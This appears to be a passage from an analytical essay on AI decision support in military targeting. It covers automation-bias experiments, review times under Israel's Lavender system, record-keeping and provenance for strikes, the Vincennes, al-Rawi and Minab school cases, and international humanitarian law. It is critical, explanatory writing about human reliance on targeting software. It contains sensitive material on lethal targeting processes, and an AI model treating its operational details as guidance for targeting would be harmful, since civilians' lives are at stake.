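The researchers reminded participants that mistakes could kill children, and the robot told them it was fallible. In fact, it agreed or disagreed with them at random.

The first experiment had 135 participants from a university. When the robot disagreed, they reversed their identification in 58.3% of cases, and their accuracy fell from 72.1% to 53.8%. In the second experiment, with 423 people online, the reversal rate was 67.3% and accuracy fell from 65.0% to 41.3%, which is worse than chance. Participants changed their decisions about firing about as often as their identifications. The robot disagreed at random, so participants would have done best to ignore its disagreement.

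The robot's appearance made little difference. People changed their answers in 65.1% of disagreements with an inert machine that displayed its answer as text, and in 67.9% of those with a talking humanoid. The participants' confidence seems to have mattered more. Those who changed their answers had rated their confidence in their first answer at about 50 out of 100, compared with about 66 for those who didn't change.

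Holbrook and colleagues say they did not intend the task to model real targeting. Their participants were civilians who had to rely on memory, whereas a military analyst can often replay the video or ask a colleague. But the task does resemble war in that nobody told the participants whether their answers were right, just as an analyst may never find out who was in the building.

Horowitz and Kahn gave 9,000 adults in nine countries a task that allowed more checking. Participants learned to distinguish friendly from enemy aircraft by the shape of the wings and tail. They then had seven or ten seconds to identify each of ten aircraft, with some features partly or fully hidden. After most answers, an AI or a human analyst offered advice, which was right or wrong at random, and participants could then change their answer.

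People with a moderate background in AI were the most likely to switch their answer after advice from the AI. Their estimated chance of switching was 25%, compared with 20% for people with the least background and 16% for those with the most. These figures include switches to the right answer, so they don't measure how often the AI misled people.

In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues ran the same experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The comparison covered only the AI's advice on the easier pictures, where participants could check the answer against a guide.

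The cadets followed wrong advice in 3.9% of trials and the civilians in 9.0%. Those percentages seem to be shares of all trials, including those with correct advice. Among trials with wrong advice, the estimated rates are 8.3% and 18.2% in a statistical model that adjusts for age, practice scores and other differences.

The study also reports that cadets rejected correct advice in 44.4% of trials and civilians in 45.1%, which would make algorithm aversion the much more common error. These figures are probably too high. Each cadet had five easy trials, and four of the nine randomly assigned conditions involved an AI, so 236 cadets should have produced about 524 trials with AI advice (236 × 5 × 4/9). The analysis contains 516, nearly all of the expected number, so it appears to include trials in which the advice matched the cadet's first answer. A cadet whose first answer was right and who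 kept it would then count as having rejected correct advice.

The cadets also responded to a single sentence about how much testing the adviser had undergone. They switched in 8.5% of cases after reading that the adviser had been tested extensively and in 4.6% after reading that testing was still under way. The civilians switched at nearly the same rate under both descriptions, 11.7% and 11.4% respectively. Kahn and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the cadets' trust was better calibrated. But the advice was equally likely to be right under either description, so the cadets were believing a label that had no bearing on accuracy. Believing such labels is useful in an army only if someone has checked that they are true.

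Cadets resemble the people who will approve strikes more closely than the other participants do, but they are still students, and fewer than half of those invited took part. They had also lived with public AI tools for three years longer than the civilians, who answered in 2022. Horowitz told Defense One (2026) that the cadets' training is "probably not representative of the average military right now", though he thinks it suggests that training against automation bias could work. The comparison can't prove that such training works, because the cadets weren't randomly assigned to West Point.

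People followed bad advice much less often in the aircraft task than in the drone task. The two rates aren't directly comparable, because Holbrook and colleagues counted only the cases in which the robot disagreed. Still, the difference fits the idea that people defer less when they can check the evidence themselves.

### When the software gives reasons

These experiments show how people treat advice that comes without reasons. Research funded by the US Army has tested displays that give more information for a different job, managing several uncrewed vehicles. In *Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management* (Mercado and colleagues, 2016), participants gave orders to the vehicles through a computer while a software agent recommended a first and a second plan for each mission. Every participant worked with three levels of transparency, which differed in how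 much information they gave about the agent.

*Effects Of Agent Transparency On Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness* (2017) covers two studies of such displays. It reports that transparency can improve operators' performance and help them trust the agent to the right degree, without necessarily adding to their workload. Trust rose with more information but stopped rising when the display also showed uncertainty, which is a good result if the operators had learned when to doubt the agent.

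These are the most encouraging findings for explanation, but they may not apply to recognising targets. An operator can judge whether a recommended route makes sense, while an analyst with a blurred picture and a label has much less to reason about.

Explanations can also make people accept wrong advice. In *Does the Whole Exceed Its Parts?* (2021), Bansal and colleagues had people classify reviews and answer law-school admission test questions with help from an AI that was about as accurate as they were. Adding explanations made participants more likely to accept the AI's answer, whether it was right or wrong, and did not make their final answers more accurate. The participants were civilians in no danger, which limits the comparison with combat, but nothing about combat suggests that it would make soldiers read explanations more critically.

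Kahn and colleagues give a similar warning, based on earlier research. Explanations that are simplistic or mentally demanding can make misplaced trust more likely, especially among people who know little about AI. The designs that work best against automation bias push users to think critically about an output and verify it independently.

DARPA's programme, by contrast, found that explanations were most useful when the AI was wrong. The findings need not conflict, because an explanation exposes an error only if it gives the reader something she knows to be false or can check. An analyst who learns that a score is based on a database entry can look up the entry. But if the screen highlights a row of tubes on a truck, she learns only that the software detected the same tubes she did, and she may become more confident for no good reason.

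### Gospel, Lavender and the 20-second review

The best-known claims about human review in wartime concern Israel's Lavender, which scores people, and Gospel, which recommends buildings and other structures as targets. Both increase the number of targets people have to check. Aviv Kochavi, who led the Israeli military until January 2023, said its AI-assisted targeting division produced 100 targets a day during the 2021 fighting in Gaza, compared with about 50 a year in the past.

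In April 2024 the magazine +972 published an investigation based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers. One said he spent about 20 seconds on each target that Lavender had flagged, handled dozens a day, and added nothing except a stamp of approval. According to the investigation, officers often checked only that the target was male, even though they knew that Lavender was wrong about roughly one in ten of the people it flagged.

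The Israeli military replied that it does not use AI to identify terrorist operatives or to predict whether someone is one. It described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence. It said analysts must independently verify that each target meets the legal definition and the military's own restrictions. That requirement is compatible with the officer's story, since a tired officer can do the check with only a glance. The denial that AI identifies people is harder to reconcile with the magazine's account.

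Kahn and colleagues doubt the story for another reason. In a footnote citing a Washington Post report, they think the claim that operators had only seconds was probably wrong, and that the use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence Israeli commanders had decided to accept. They add no evidence of their own. If they are right, a better explanation on the analyst's screen would have changed little, because the important decision was what level of confidence to accept.

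In *AI in Military Decision Support Systems*, Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang (2024) review the reports on Gospel and Lavender and caution that it is difficult to establish what part such software played in any particular attack without privileged access.

### How much time there is for each target

If one team had reviewed the 1,000 targets of the first day of the war on Iran one after another, working all 24 hours without a break, it would have had about 86 seconds for each. For the 13,000 targets of the first month, the average would have been about 200 seconds.

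The actual time must have been longer for many targets, because staff had prepared many of them before the war and several teams can work in parallel. Ten teams would have more than 14 minutes per target, and 42 teams would have about an hour. Staff still have to review a prepared target on the day, but they check whether anything has changed since someone last looked rather than work out what a building is.

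More teams also require more people, and armies buy this software partly to reduce staff. Kahn and colleagues cite research in which 20 people using Maven performed about as well as a targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq that relied on more than 2,000. If an army cuts its staff on that scale, few people will be left to review targets in parallel.

Maven saves time partly by combining steps. *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI* (Lyngaas, 2026) describes a Palantir video in which Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief AI officer, recalls that the same work used to take "about eight or nine systems", with people moving detections between them by hand. The transfers were slow, but each one gave someone a chance to notice a mistake.

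The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) commissioned the researcher Arthur Holland Michel to study this kind of software. The ICRC's published observations on his report, *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions*, highlight his finding that merging many steps into one output can leave the user to decide only whether to rely on the system. That decision gets harder as the software merges more steps. Holland Michel also suggests that users may be willing to examine an output but unable to find its errors, because they cannot see the assumptions behind it.

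The ICRC wants users to have enough time to deliberate and a way to check each output against another source. It points out that the US Army recognises in its own guidance that "tactical patience", or deliberately slowing down, can reduce civilian casualties. It also doubts that a commander who relies on one system's output alone has met the legal duty to assess the information available. The law measures that duty against what a reasonable commander would have done.

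Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth has answered such concerns by insisting that humans make the decisions. But witnesses at a congressional hearing in September 2026 argued that human approval may not amount to control if the approver lacks the time or information to challenge the system (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

### What an analyst could use at that pace

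An analyst can probably read two or three short facts in 86 seconds and follow up on one of them. The most useful facts help her decide what to check. For the vehicle that scored 0.90, the screen could show that the software flagged it only because of a ten-year-old location record. She would know at once that she needs a recent picture of the place. The screen could also show how often the system errs on similar scenes.

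A heat map is less suitable because the person deciding has to interpret it, and it may give her nothing to look up. A language model's written reasoning takes longer to read. Tracing a network's internal features is far too slow for a decision about a particular target, though it could help engineers test a system before an army adopts it.

At 20 seconds per target, even the short facts would be of little use, since the analyst could read the warning but not act on it. The interface would have to do more than display the warning. For example, it could hold back any target that depends on an old record or a single source until someone had checked it, and reject any target that nobody approved in time. Such rules would slow down some strikes on real launchers, which is a serious drawback when the launchers are about to fire. War on the Rocks' *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill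 Chain* argues that allied governments should decide now, before fully integrating these systems, which judgments to reserve for people.

Making the analyst record her own judgment before she sees the software's is unlikely to be a sufficient safeguard. The participants in the drone and aircraft experiments all recorded their own judgments first, and in the drone task they still reversed most of their answers when the robot disagreed. Giving the analyst access to independent evidence seems more promising.

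Training could also help, and *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) recommends it alongside changes to design and procedures. Practice with feedback, which Holbrook's participants never got, would probably help more than lectures on automation bias. An army could plant false targets in exercises, tell analysts afterwards which ones they had missed, and record how often they accepted wrong outputs and how often they rejected correct ones. It would need both measures, because an analyst could get a perfect score on the first by rejecting everything.

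The tests would need to be large. If an analyst catches all 30 planted errors, her true miss rate could still be almost 10%, at the usual 95% confidence level. To show that it is below about 1%, she would have to catch 300 in a row. The exercises would also have to run at wartime speed, since someone who finds every error with ten minutes to look may miss many with only 86 seconds.

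## Traceability and the record a decision leaves

Whether a decision is traceable depends on what the records of it contain. An army can measure how often its analysts accept wrong labels only if it records what they saw and did. Investigators need the same records after a strike, when the people involved may have forgotten the details or have reasons to misremember them.

### What the record must hold

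For the truck in the orchard, a full record might look like this.

| Part of the record | Entry for the truck | What an investigator can find out from it |
|---|---|---|
| Source and age of the data | Drone video, frame filmed at 14:02; map of the orchard, four years old | Whether the evidence was out of date |
| Model version and settings | Image model 3.2, flags anything above 0.70 | Whether the army still uses a model that makes this mistake |
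| Output and stated confidence | "Rocket launcher", 0.91 | Whether the software was wrong or someone misread it |
| What the operator saw | Cropped picture, label and score, but not the age of the map | Whether the analyst could have noticed the error |
| Who approved, and when | Analyst confirmed at 14:05, colonel approved at 14:09 | Who had the final say, and how long each person took |
| Ground for approval | "Launcher in range of our troops, no civilians seen" | Whether the colonel had any evidence besides the label |

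A log can easily include the model's output but omit what the analyst's screen showed. An investigator who has only the output can't tell whether the analyst ignored a warning or never saw it, because the interface may have put it behind a tab.

The officer's reason for approval is the hardest part to record well. If officers can select "confirmed military target" from a drop-down menu, many records will give that same reason. A sentence in the officer's own words takes longer to write but is more likely to show what he was relying on.

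Times are easier to record, and they can settle arguments about human review. If the Israeli military logged when each officer opened and approved a target, the log would show whether the 20-second reviews of Lavender's targets were typical, though not how carefully the officers were thinking.

The record also lets engineers explain a decision later. If the army keeps the video frame and the exact model, they can rerun the model months afterwards and calculate Shapley values or a saliency map. No explanation method can recover what happened if the army has deleted either one.

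### Provenance, versions and tampering

A provenance label records where a piece of data came from, how old it is and who has handled it. A single target file can have separate dates for when a satellite took the picture, when an analyst described it and when someone last confirmed the entry. A file confirmed last month may rest on a picture from seven years ago. If the screen displays only the most recent date, the evidence will look newer than it is.

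Labels also have to remain attached after data fusion. Suppose software combines a satellite picture, an intercepted call and an informant's report into a single score. If the score is labelled only with the time of the calculation, the analyst can't see how old the picture is. And if the informant got his story from the man on the intercepted call, the software will count one claim twice unless the labels show the common origin.

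Version control gives every version of a program its own identifier and keeps the old versions. For a machine-learning model, the identifier has to cover the weights and settings as well as the code. Lowering the threshold for flagging a truck from 0.70 to 0.60, for example, makes the system flag more trucks even though the model is unchanged. With a language model, engineers also need a record of the instructions and documents it received. They should save its answer too, because language models usually choose their words partly at random and may answer differently the second time.

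A tamper-evident log lets investigators detect later changes to the record. It relies on a hash function, which turns any file into a short string of characters that serves as a fingerprint. Changing one letter of the file produces a completely different fingerprint, and with a good hash function nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same one. Each log entry is stored with a fingerprint calculated from that entry and the fingerprint before it:

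fingerprint₅ = hash(entry₅, fingerprint₄)

If an officer later alters the approval time in entry 5, that entry's fingerprint no longer matches, and neither do the fingerprints of later entries. The officer could recalculate them all, so someone outside the unit, such as an inspector general, has to hold a recent fingerprint for comparison.

This method reveals changes but doesn't prevent them or make the original entry accurate. If a database lists a school as a naval base, the log will preserve that mistake. It will also omit anything people agreed by phone and never entered.

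### Weapons that keep learning

Most AI systems learn from a fixed set of examples and then stop, but a continual-learning system keeps updating itself from new data after deployment. The researcher Ayeza Areej argues in Homeland Security News Wire's *When Weapons Can Learn, Humans Need to Stay in Control* that such systems undermine certification, because a certificate covers a system as it was at one time and under certain conditions. An enemy can also use camouflage and deception to distort what such a system learns.

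Continual learning makes it hard to establish which version of a model made a decision. Suppose ten drones leave the factory with the same certified model, and each updates its copy once a minute from what it films. After one day, they have produced 14,400 untested versions. One drone might score a farm truck at 0.69 in the morning and 0.71 in the afternoon, crossing the threshold of 0.70, but investigators who test the factory version would find nothing wrong.

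The drone could save a copy of its model after every update. A model with 50 million weights, at two bytes each, takes up 100 megabytes, so a drone that updates once a minute would fill 144 gigabytes a day. Saving a copy only when the drone flags a target would need far less space. Engineers could also keep the factory model and all the data the drone learned from, then repeat the updates in order, but this works only if the computation is exactly repeatable.

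The simplest solution is to stop the weapon from learning during missions. Engineers would update it between missions, test the result and give it a new version number. The army would lose some of the adaptability it wanted from a learning weapon, but it would know which tested version it was using on each mission.

Areej's recent examples from Ukraine involve autonomous weapons that, as far as anyone has reported, do not learn in the field. The examples still show how little evidence investigators may have. In July 2026 a Russian drone killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia. Ukrainian air-defence commanders concluded that it had guided itself, because it carried an Nvidia chip and cameras but apparently no antenna for contacting an operator. They had to infer this from the hardware, although a log could have recorded it directly.

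### USS Vincennes

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. According to the Iran Chamber Society's *Shooting Down Iran Air Flight 655*, the ship's radar, command and weapons-control computers had recorded on magnetic tape the signals they processed. The tapes showed an aircraft climbing steadily on a nearly constant heading. Its transponder was sending a code in Mode III, which airliners use.

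The U.S. Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) compares the recorded data with the crew's reports, which differed from it. Shortly after the airliner took off, an operator detected a Mode II signal, which the ship's intelligence associated with Iranian F-14 fighters, and announced an F-14. The airliner was not sending that signal. The operator had set his equipment to query the area around Bandar Abbas airport, and it did not automatically follow the airliner as it flew away, so the signal may have come from another aircraft.

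The second error concerned altitude. The captain received correct figures until the aircraft was about 15 nautical miles away. Somewhere between 15 and 12 miles, the tactical information coordinator began reporting that it was descending. The captain decided to fire 20 to 30 seconds after the first report. The airliner was above 13,000 feet and still climbing.

Three other members of the crew supported the coordinator, though they may not have reached that view independently. The investigators found that the sensor data were accurate but could not satisfactorily reconcile the reports of a descent with the data. The tapes therefore showed that the error occurred between the ship's sensors and its captain, but not why it happened.

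The tapes were still valuable. The Los Angeles Times' *2 Gulf Ships Reported Jet Not Descending* recounts that the frigate USS Sides and the Dubai control tower had also reported no descent. But defence officials were stressing at the time that the Vincennes' radar was much more accurate than a frigate's. Without the tapes, officials could have cited four crew members and the better radar to dispute the other witnesses' reports.

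The official report also conflicts with the account by Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, in which the crew rejected a correct identification by the ship's Aegis system. Admiral William Crowe, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote in his review of the investigation that nobody had ever advertised Aegis as able to identify aircraft types, so people had to make that judgment. The crew misread accurate data, so the Vincennes is a poor example of algorithm aversion.

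No model had classified the aircraft, so a model explanation would have added nothing. A better display might have helped, and Crowe recommended looking at ways to show "ascending" or "descending" on the large screen so that the captain would not depend on someone reading out numbers. A label showing the source of the Mode II signal might also have exposed the first error.

Crowe doubted that either mistake was decisive. The captain was fighting small boats at the time, the aircraft was approaching from a military airfield and had not answered warnings, and he had less than five minutes to decide. Crowe thought the captain would have had to treat an unidentified aircraft the same way as an F-14. A tape cannot show what the captain would have done with correct information. Although the decision was unusually traceable, the Pentagon punished nobody on board. Crowe found no culpable conduct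 on the ship, and the Defense Secretary had an officer's administrative censure withdrawn.

### The strike that killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi

Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old Iraqi student, died on the night of 2–3 February 2024 when an American strike hit a parked car a few metres from him. US forces attacked more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria that night. Later that month Schuyler Moore, the chief technology officer of US Central Command, said that machine-learning software from Project Maven had helped identify the targets.

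The military eventually accepted that it had killed one civilian in the strikes. Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026), a joint investigation with *The Independent*, identified him as al-Rawi. His family had received a condolence letter that did not describe the circumstances of the strike, and his brother says the family received no payment.

The reporters asked Central Command whether AI had caused the error. A spokesperson first replied that a comprehensive internal investigation had found "no indication that AI was used at any point in the targeting process." The spokesperson then said that Central Command had "no way of knowing" whether this strike was one of those Moore had described.

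The second statement might mean only that the spokesperson didn't know which strikes Moore had in mind. But that wouldn't have mattered if there had been a usable record, because anyone with access could have looked up the target and seen whether software had flagged it.

The first statement is also weaker than it sounds, because finding no indication of AI in a file is informative only if the file would have recorded its use. Airwars has reviewed hundreds of the US military's civilian harm assessments and reports that these assessments have not examined the technology used to select targets.

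The answer would affect what the military should fix. According to Airwars, Maven's accuracy can fall below 30% in desert terrain like that of western Iraq. Engineers need to know if the software mistook an ordinary car for a threat, but changing the software would not help if people chose the car on other evidence. The car may also have been the intended target, in which case the failure may have been not noticing the man beside it.

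An explanation of Maven's output could help with the first of these possibilities, but only after someone had established that Maven produced an output about this car. Investigators need a record to establish that, but a single entry would be enough to show whether an AI system had contributed to the target file.

In 2025, Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, then director of the US National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which runs part of Maven, said the agency used AI so routinely that it had created a standard disclosure for intelligence products made with it. This provenance label would have answered the reporters' question if it had existed in 2024 and stayed with the information. It fails if an analyst copies the coordinates into a target file without it.

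### The school in Minab

The strike on the school in Minab on 28 February 2026 left far more evidence, though most of what the public knows about the decision comes from anonymous sources. Even the death toll is uncertain. WBOI's *New report details airstrike on Iranian school* (2026), an NPR interview, gives a toll of at least 156, including 120 children and 26 teachers, based on reporting by Drop Site News. Iranian state media counted 168 children and 14 adults, according to Egypt Independent.

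President Trump at first suggested that Iran had hit the school. Weapons analysts then identified fragments from the site as parts of a Tomahawk, an American missile that Iran does not have. On 11 March, Bowman, Lonsdorf and Brumfiel (2026), in *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school*, cited an unnamed official who said that a preliminary assessment had found the United States at fault and that the military had opened a formal investigation.

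The first explanations blamed people. Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, quotes a New York Times report of the same day in which officials attributed the strike to "human error in wartime" and thought new technology was an unlikely cause. A week later Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, gave a fuller account, mostly from former military officials and other unnamed sources. They said that the compound would have been on a list of targets the US military had built over decades, and that human reviewers would have looked at it again 24 to 48 hours before the strike. If anything had looked odd, the reviewers would normally have asked for software to compare old and new satellite pictures, but the sources did not know whether anyone had asked.

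He concluded that AI might have prevented the disaster, since even a scan of Iranian business listings turned up the school. This is plausible, but it doesn't show that AI played no part. People can put a wrong entry in a database, and others can then trust software too much to check it.

In September a Bloomberg investigation, based on more than two dozen anonymous current and former officials, reported that the Pentagon's own review had found both problems. NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School* gives the fullest summary. The Free Press Journal, Hindustan Times and Zee News retell the same investigation, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

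According to these officials, the main military intelligence database had listed the site for years as a facility of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. In 2019 an analyst noticed changes there and recorded them in a system not connected to that database. The full headline of The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* describes the note as "saying one was a school", but the accounts of Bloomberg's reporting mention only remarks about modifications to the site. The difference matters because a remark about modifications is much easier to overlook than a warning that the site was a school.

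The wrong classification then entered Maven along with those of other possible targets, and the site became a recommended target for the first day. The officials said the Central Command staff who expected Maven to flag outdated intelligence had relied on it too much. The order for an overwhelming first attack had also shortened the time for review.

The Pentagon had meanwhile cut its civilian harm prevention staff by about 90%. Central Command's team had gone from ten people to one. No specialist in preventing civilian harm reviewed the site, and the rules did not require such a review.

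Palantir disclaims responsibility for the data and said that no evidence showed its software was at fault. Two people familiar with its contracts agreed that the government is primarily responsible for the data, but added that users often understand such tools differently from how the contract describes them. Palantir's statement and the officials' account can both be true, because Maven may have worked exactly as specified while its users relied on a check that it did not perform.

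According to a person familiar with the matter, Palantir has since added a function that reviews the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies. The person said the function had already found some anomalies. This suggests that such a check was technically possible, but it doesn't establish that the company had a duty to provide it before the war.

The New York Times reported in June that targeting officials had used satellite pictures about seven years old that did not show the school. Pictures of that age would date from around 2019, but commercial images show that builders had finished the walls and entrances separating the school from the base by 2017, and an image from 2018 shows painted walls, a football pitch and play markings. Either the officials' pictures were older than reported, or the school was visible and nobody recognised it. Newer pictures would fix the first problem,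 and better analysis would fix the second. Storing each picture's date with the target file would help show which problem occurred.

If a model explanation had shown that Maven's recommendation rested mainly on the database entry, a reviewer might have looked up the site. But the explanation would probably not have revealed the entry's age, and it could not have included the 2019 remarks, which were in a system Maven apparently couldn't access. The reviewer needed a provenance label to see the entry's age and a link between the two systems to see the remarks.

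The Pentagon's investigators seem to have had plenty of material. The Free Press Journal lists intelligence databases, satellite images, targeting records, communications and computer logs. These showed that the people involved remained highly confident that the site belonged to the Revolutionary Guard. The decision may therefore be largely traceable inside the Pentagon, but outsiders still can't see what the reviewers had on their screens or who gave the final approval.

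Less of the evidence is on the record. That part includes the missile fragments, the commercial satellite images, Palantir's reply and Admiral Cooper's statement on 19 May that preliminary findings had "correlated" the strike with US forces. He also told Congress that the investigation was "coming to an end", according to Bloomberg Government's *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (2026).

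In September, without the Pentagon's report, a United Nations fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks, both in Minab and in a strike on the city of Lamerd that killed 22 people. The mission also held that the failure to verify the target "went beyond negligence". The finding is not binding. A White House spokeswoman dismissed it by attacking the UN Human Rights Council, to which the mission reports, and did not address the evidence.

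The Pentagon has changed its stated reasons for withholding its report. Egypt Independent reports that the findings reached Central Command in April and that an official attributed the delay to the need for further study of failures going back years. AP (2026) noted in July that the military had evidence almost immediately.

In October, a Bloomberg story in The Straits Times, *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*, reported that advisers to Hegseth intended to hold the report until after the congressional elections at the earliest. The story again relied on unnamed sources, and the Pentagon said only that the investigation was continuing. A House bill would require the Pentagon to give the armed services committee the report within 30 days of completion, but that deadline is weak as long as the Pentagon decides when the investigation is complete.

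### The costs of keeping records

Minab shows how secrecy affects a record that already exists. Another investigation from the same war illustrates that publication doesn't necessarily solve the problem either. An Iranian drone killed six American soldiers at a command post in Kuwait on 1 March 2026. CBS News' *Army investigation defends handling of deadly Iranian drone strike* describes a heavily redacted report of nearly 400 pages that the Army has not made public. Officers briefed the families in person. After about three hours, one relative said she wished the briefing had given her more than she had the day before.

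Some of this secrecy protects real sources. A satellite picture can reveal how sharp the camera is, and an intercepted call can reveal which phones the Americans are monitoring. But the date of a picture usually gives away much less than the picture, and so does a statement that AI contributed to a particular target. An army could design its records so that such entries are easy to separate and release. Investigators with security clearance could read the rest, and a state needs such investigators anyway to meet its duty to investigate possible war crimes.

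Storing a record of each strike should be fairly easy, at least at a headquarters. If the US military had kept one gigabyte of images, logs and text for each of the 13,000 targets it struck in the first weeks of the war on Iran, the total would have been 13 terabytes, which fits on a single large hard drive. But one drone that films continuously at five megabits per second produces 54 gigabytes a day, and a large fleet would soon produce too much video to keep. The army therefore has to decide in advance what to delete. It should probably keep records of a sample of the vehicles that the software did not flag, because without them nobody can tell how many real launchers the software missed.

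Decisions are harder to trace when a weapon operates without a communications link. A drone that explodes on its target destroys its own log. If it transmits the log first, the enemy may detect or jam the signal. The army may have to settle for a record, made before launch, of the model version, the mission limits and the commander's order.

Records can also help an enemy who captures or steals them. A log with scores and thresholds would show the enemy how to disguise a launcher, and a central archive of target files would be an obvious objective for hackers. Encryption reduces the risk. A drone can carry a key that only encrypts the data, while the key that decrypts it stays at headquarters. The archive is harder to protect because investigators and analysts have to be able to read it.

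Traceability also requires attention. The analyst's remarks about Minab sat in a system for almost seven years and, according to the officials, had no effect on the database that mattered. More logging would not have helped, because someone needed to read the remarks or software needed to react to them, for example by suspending the site's approval as a target until an analyst had looked at a new picture. An army that suspended approval after every remark would generate many pointless checks, and busy staff might start clearing them without looking. It would have to limit automatic suspensions to changes that suggest civilian use, such as a new entrance from the street or a football pitch.

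## Accountability in law when people may be killed

A complete record can show who approved a strike and what she had on her screen, but whether she broke the law depends on what the law required her to know and check beforehand. Most of the relevant rules are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. The United States signed the treaty but never ratified it, and Israel never signed. Both still accept many of its rules on attacks as customary law, which binds states whether or not they have joined the treaty.

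These rules bind the people who plan or decide on attacks, and each rule depends on those people knowing certain facts. None of the rules mentions AI or explanations.

### What an attacker has to know

The rule of distinction allows attacks only on fighters, on civilians while they take a direct part in the fighting, and on military objectives. The truck in the orchard is a military objective if it contributes effectively to military action and destroying it would bring a definite advantage in the circumstances at the time. The colonel therefore has to judge what the truck is and what its owners are using it for now.

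Under the protocol, attackers who doubt whether a person is a civilian, or whether a school or house is in military use, must presume that the person or building is not a lawful target. The protocol doesn't specify how much doubt is enough. If the model is well calibrated, three in ten of the vehicles that score exactly 0.70 are not launchers, so the colonel could hardly claim to have no doubt about one of them. If it is poorly calibrated, he wouldn't know how much doubt to have. The presumption also protects nobody when the staff feel certain, as they apparently did about the school in Minab.

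In a 2024 article for the Lieber Institute, Scott Sullivan argues that AI targeting has the greatest promise in distinction, because software can find patterns in vast amounts of data. He is less hopeful about civilians who join the fighting. According to a US Navy legal handbook he quotes, international law does not define direct participation, so combatants must determine it honestly from all the relevant facts. A score based on phone calls and changes of address, like Lavender's, doesn't show what the person is doing today.

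The rule of proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage. The colonel has to know who is near the truck, what the munition would do to them, and how much the strike would help. Software can estimate the first two, but the third depends on the rest of the battle, since destroying a launcher matters much less if the enemy has run out of rockets. Sullivan cites Germany's position that "no abstract calculations" of military advantage are possible.

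An unreliable label distorts estimates of both military gain and civilian harm. If the truck is carrying pipes, destroying it gains nothing and its driver is a civilian. Suppose the driver is the only person nearby. If labels like this one are right 91% of the time, the colonel should expect an average of 0.09 civilian deaths per strike. If they are right only half the time for trucks in orchards, he should expect 0.5, more than five times as many, for little more than half the military gain.

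Article 57 of the protocol also requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify that a target is military, to choose weapons and methods that minimise civilian harm, and to cancel an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is civilian. "Feasible" means practically possible in the circumstances, so a unit under fire has to check less than a headquarters with a day to spare. Software can make this standard harder to meet, but it can also raise it. A staff with a tool that compares old and new satellite pictures in seconds will struggle to argue that the comparison was not feasible.

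The same article requires "constant care" to spare civilians in all military operations, not only in attacks. Sullivan notes that lawyers have understood this to require situational awareness at all times. The duty can be read broadly to cover work done long before an attack, such as keeping a target database up to date, though lawyers disagree about how far back it reaches. *The erosion of humane judgement in targeting*, a paper on AI and proportionality, argues that attackers must take constant care and all precautions before and during the proportionality assessment. On that view, they must do so even when the casualty estimate is low.

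Article 36 applies much earlier, when a state develops or buys a new weapon, means or method of warfare. The state must determine whether the law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Reviewers need to know how the system behaves where the army plans to use it. Autonomous weapons clearly need such a review, but Blanchard and Bruun find it less clear whether decision-support systems do. The ICRC argues that these systems need one if they are part of a weapon platform or influence how people use weapons. On a narrower reading, an army could give a targeting platform to thousands of analysts without an Article 36 review.

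States must investigate after an attack. The Geneva Conventions require them to search for people suspected of the gravest violations and either try them or hand them over to another state for trial. An investigator therefore has to establish what the attacker knew. Blanchard and Bruun identify the black box and the "many hands problem" as obstacles. In the second, a result reflects decisions by designers, suppliers, data staff, analysts and commanders. Decision-support systems can bring both problems into the early stages of targeting, before anyone has proposed a strike.

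### Rights to an explanation in civilian law

People in the European Union have stronger rights when software affects their ordinary lives. In 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on a case in which a mobile phone company had refused an Austrian customer a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit score. The court held that data protection law entitled her to an understandable account of how the software had used her data. Showing how different data would have changed the result, which is called a counterfactual explanation, might help, but a complex formula would not be enough.

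The EU's AI Act adds a right to an explanation of certain decisions based on a high-risk system's output, including the system's role in the decision. American law also requires lenders to give reasons when they refuse credit.

Article 2(3) of the AI Act excludes systems that states or companies supply or use exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The exclusion depends on the purpose, so a company that sells the same image software to an army and a police force must comply with the Act for the police use. The Act's preamble justifies the exclusion partly on the ground that public international law is a more suitable framework for regulating AI in the use of lethal force.

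However, that framework gives victims' families no comparable right. Additional Protocol I recognises families' right to know the fate of their relatives, but this covers what happened to the missing and the dead, not the attacker's reasons. The law of war protects people mainly through duties on the attacker before the strike. This makes some sense, because a person killed in a strike cannot use an explanation to contest the decision, as a phone customer can. But it leaves families dependent on the attacker's own investigators for an explanation.

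### Whether relying on a black box breaks the rules

Sullivan argues that opaque systems undermine the judgements these rules require. His argument runs roughly as follows.

1. The law requires a person to judge whether a target is military, whether the expected civilian harm is excessive, and whether she has taken the feasible precautions.
2. Her judgement must be honest and reasonable in light of the facts.
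3. To judge reasonably from a software recommendation, she has to know what information it rests on and how the software weighed that information.
4. A black box doesn't let her know this.
5. She therefore can't properly apply the legal standard to its output, and an attack that depends on the output may breach the rules.

If this is right, the attack could be unlawful even if the truck turned out to be a launcher.

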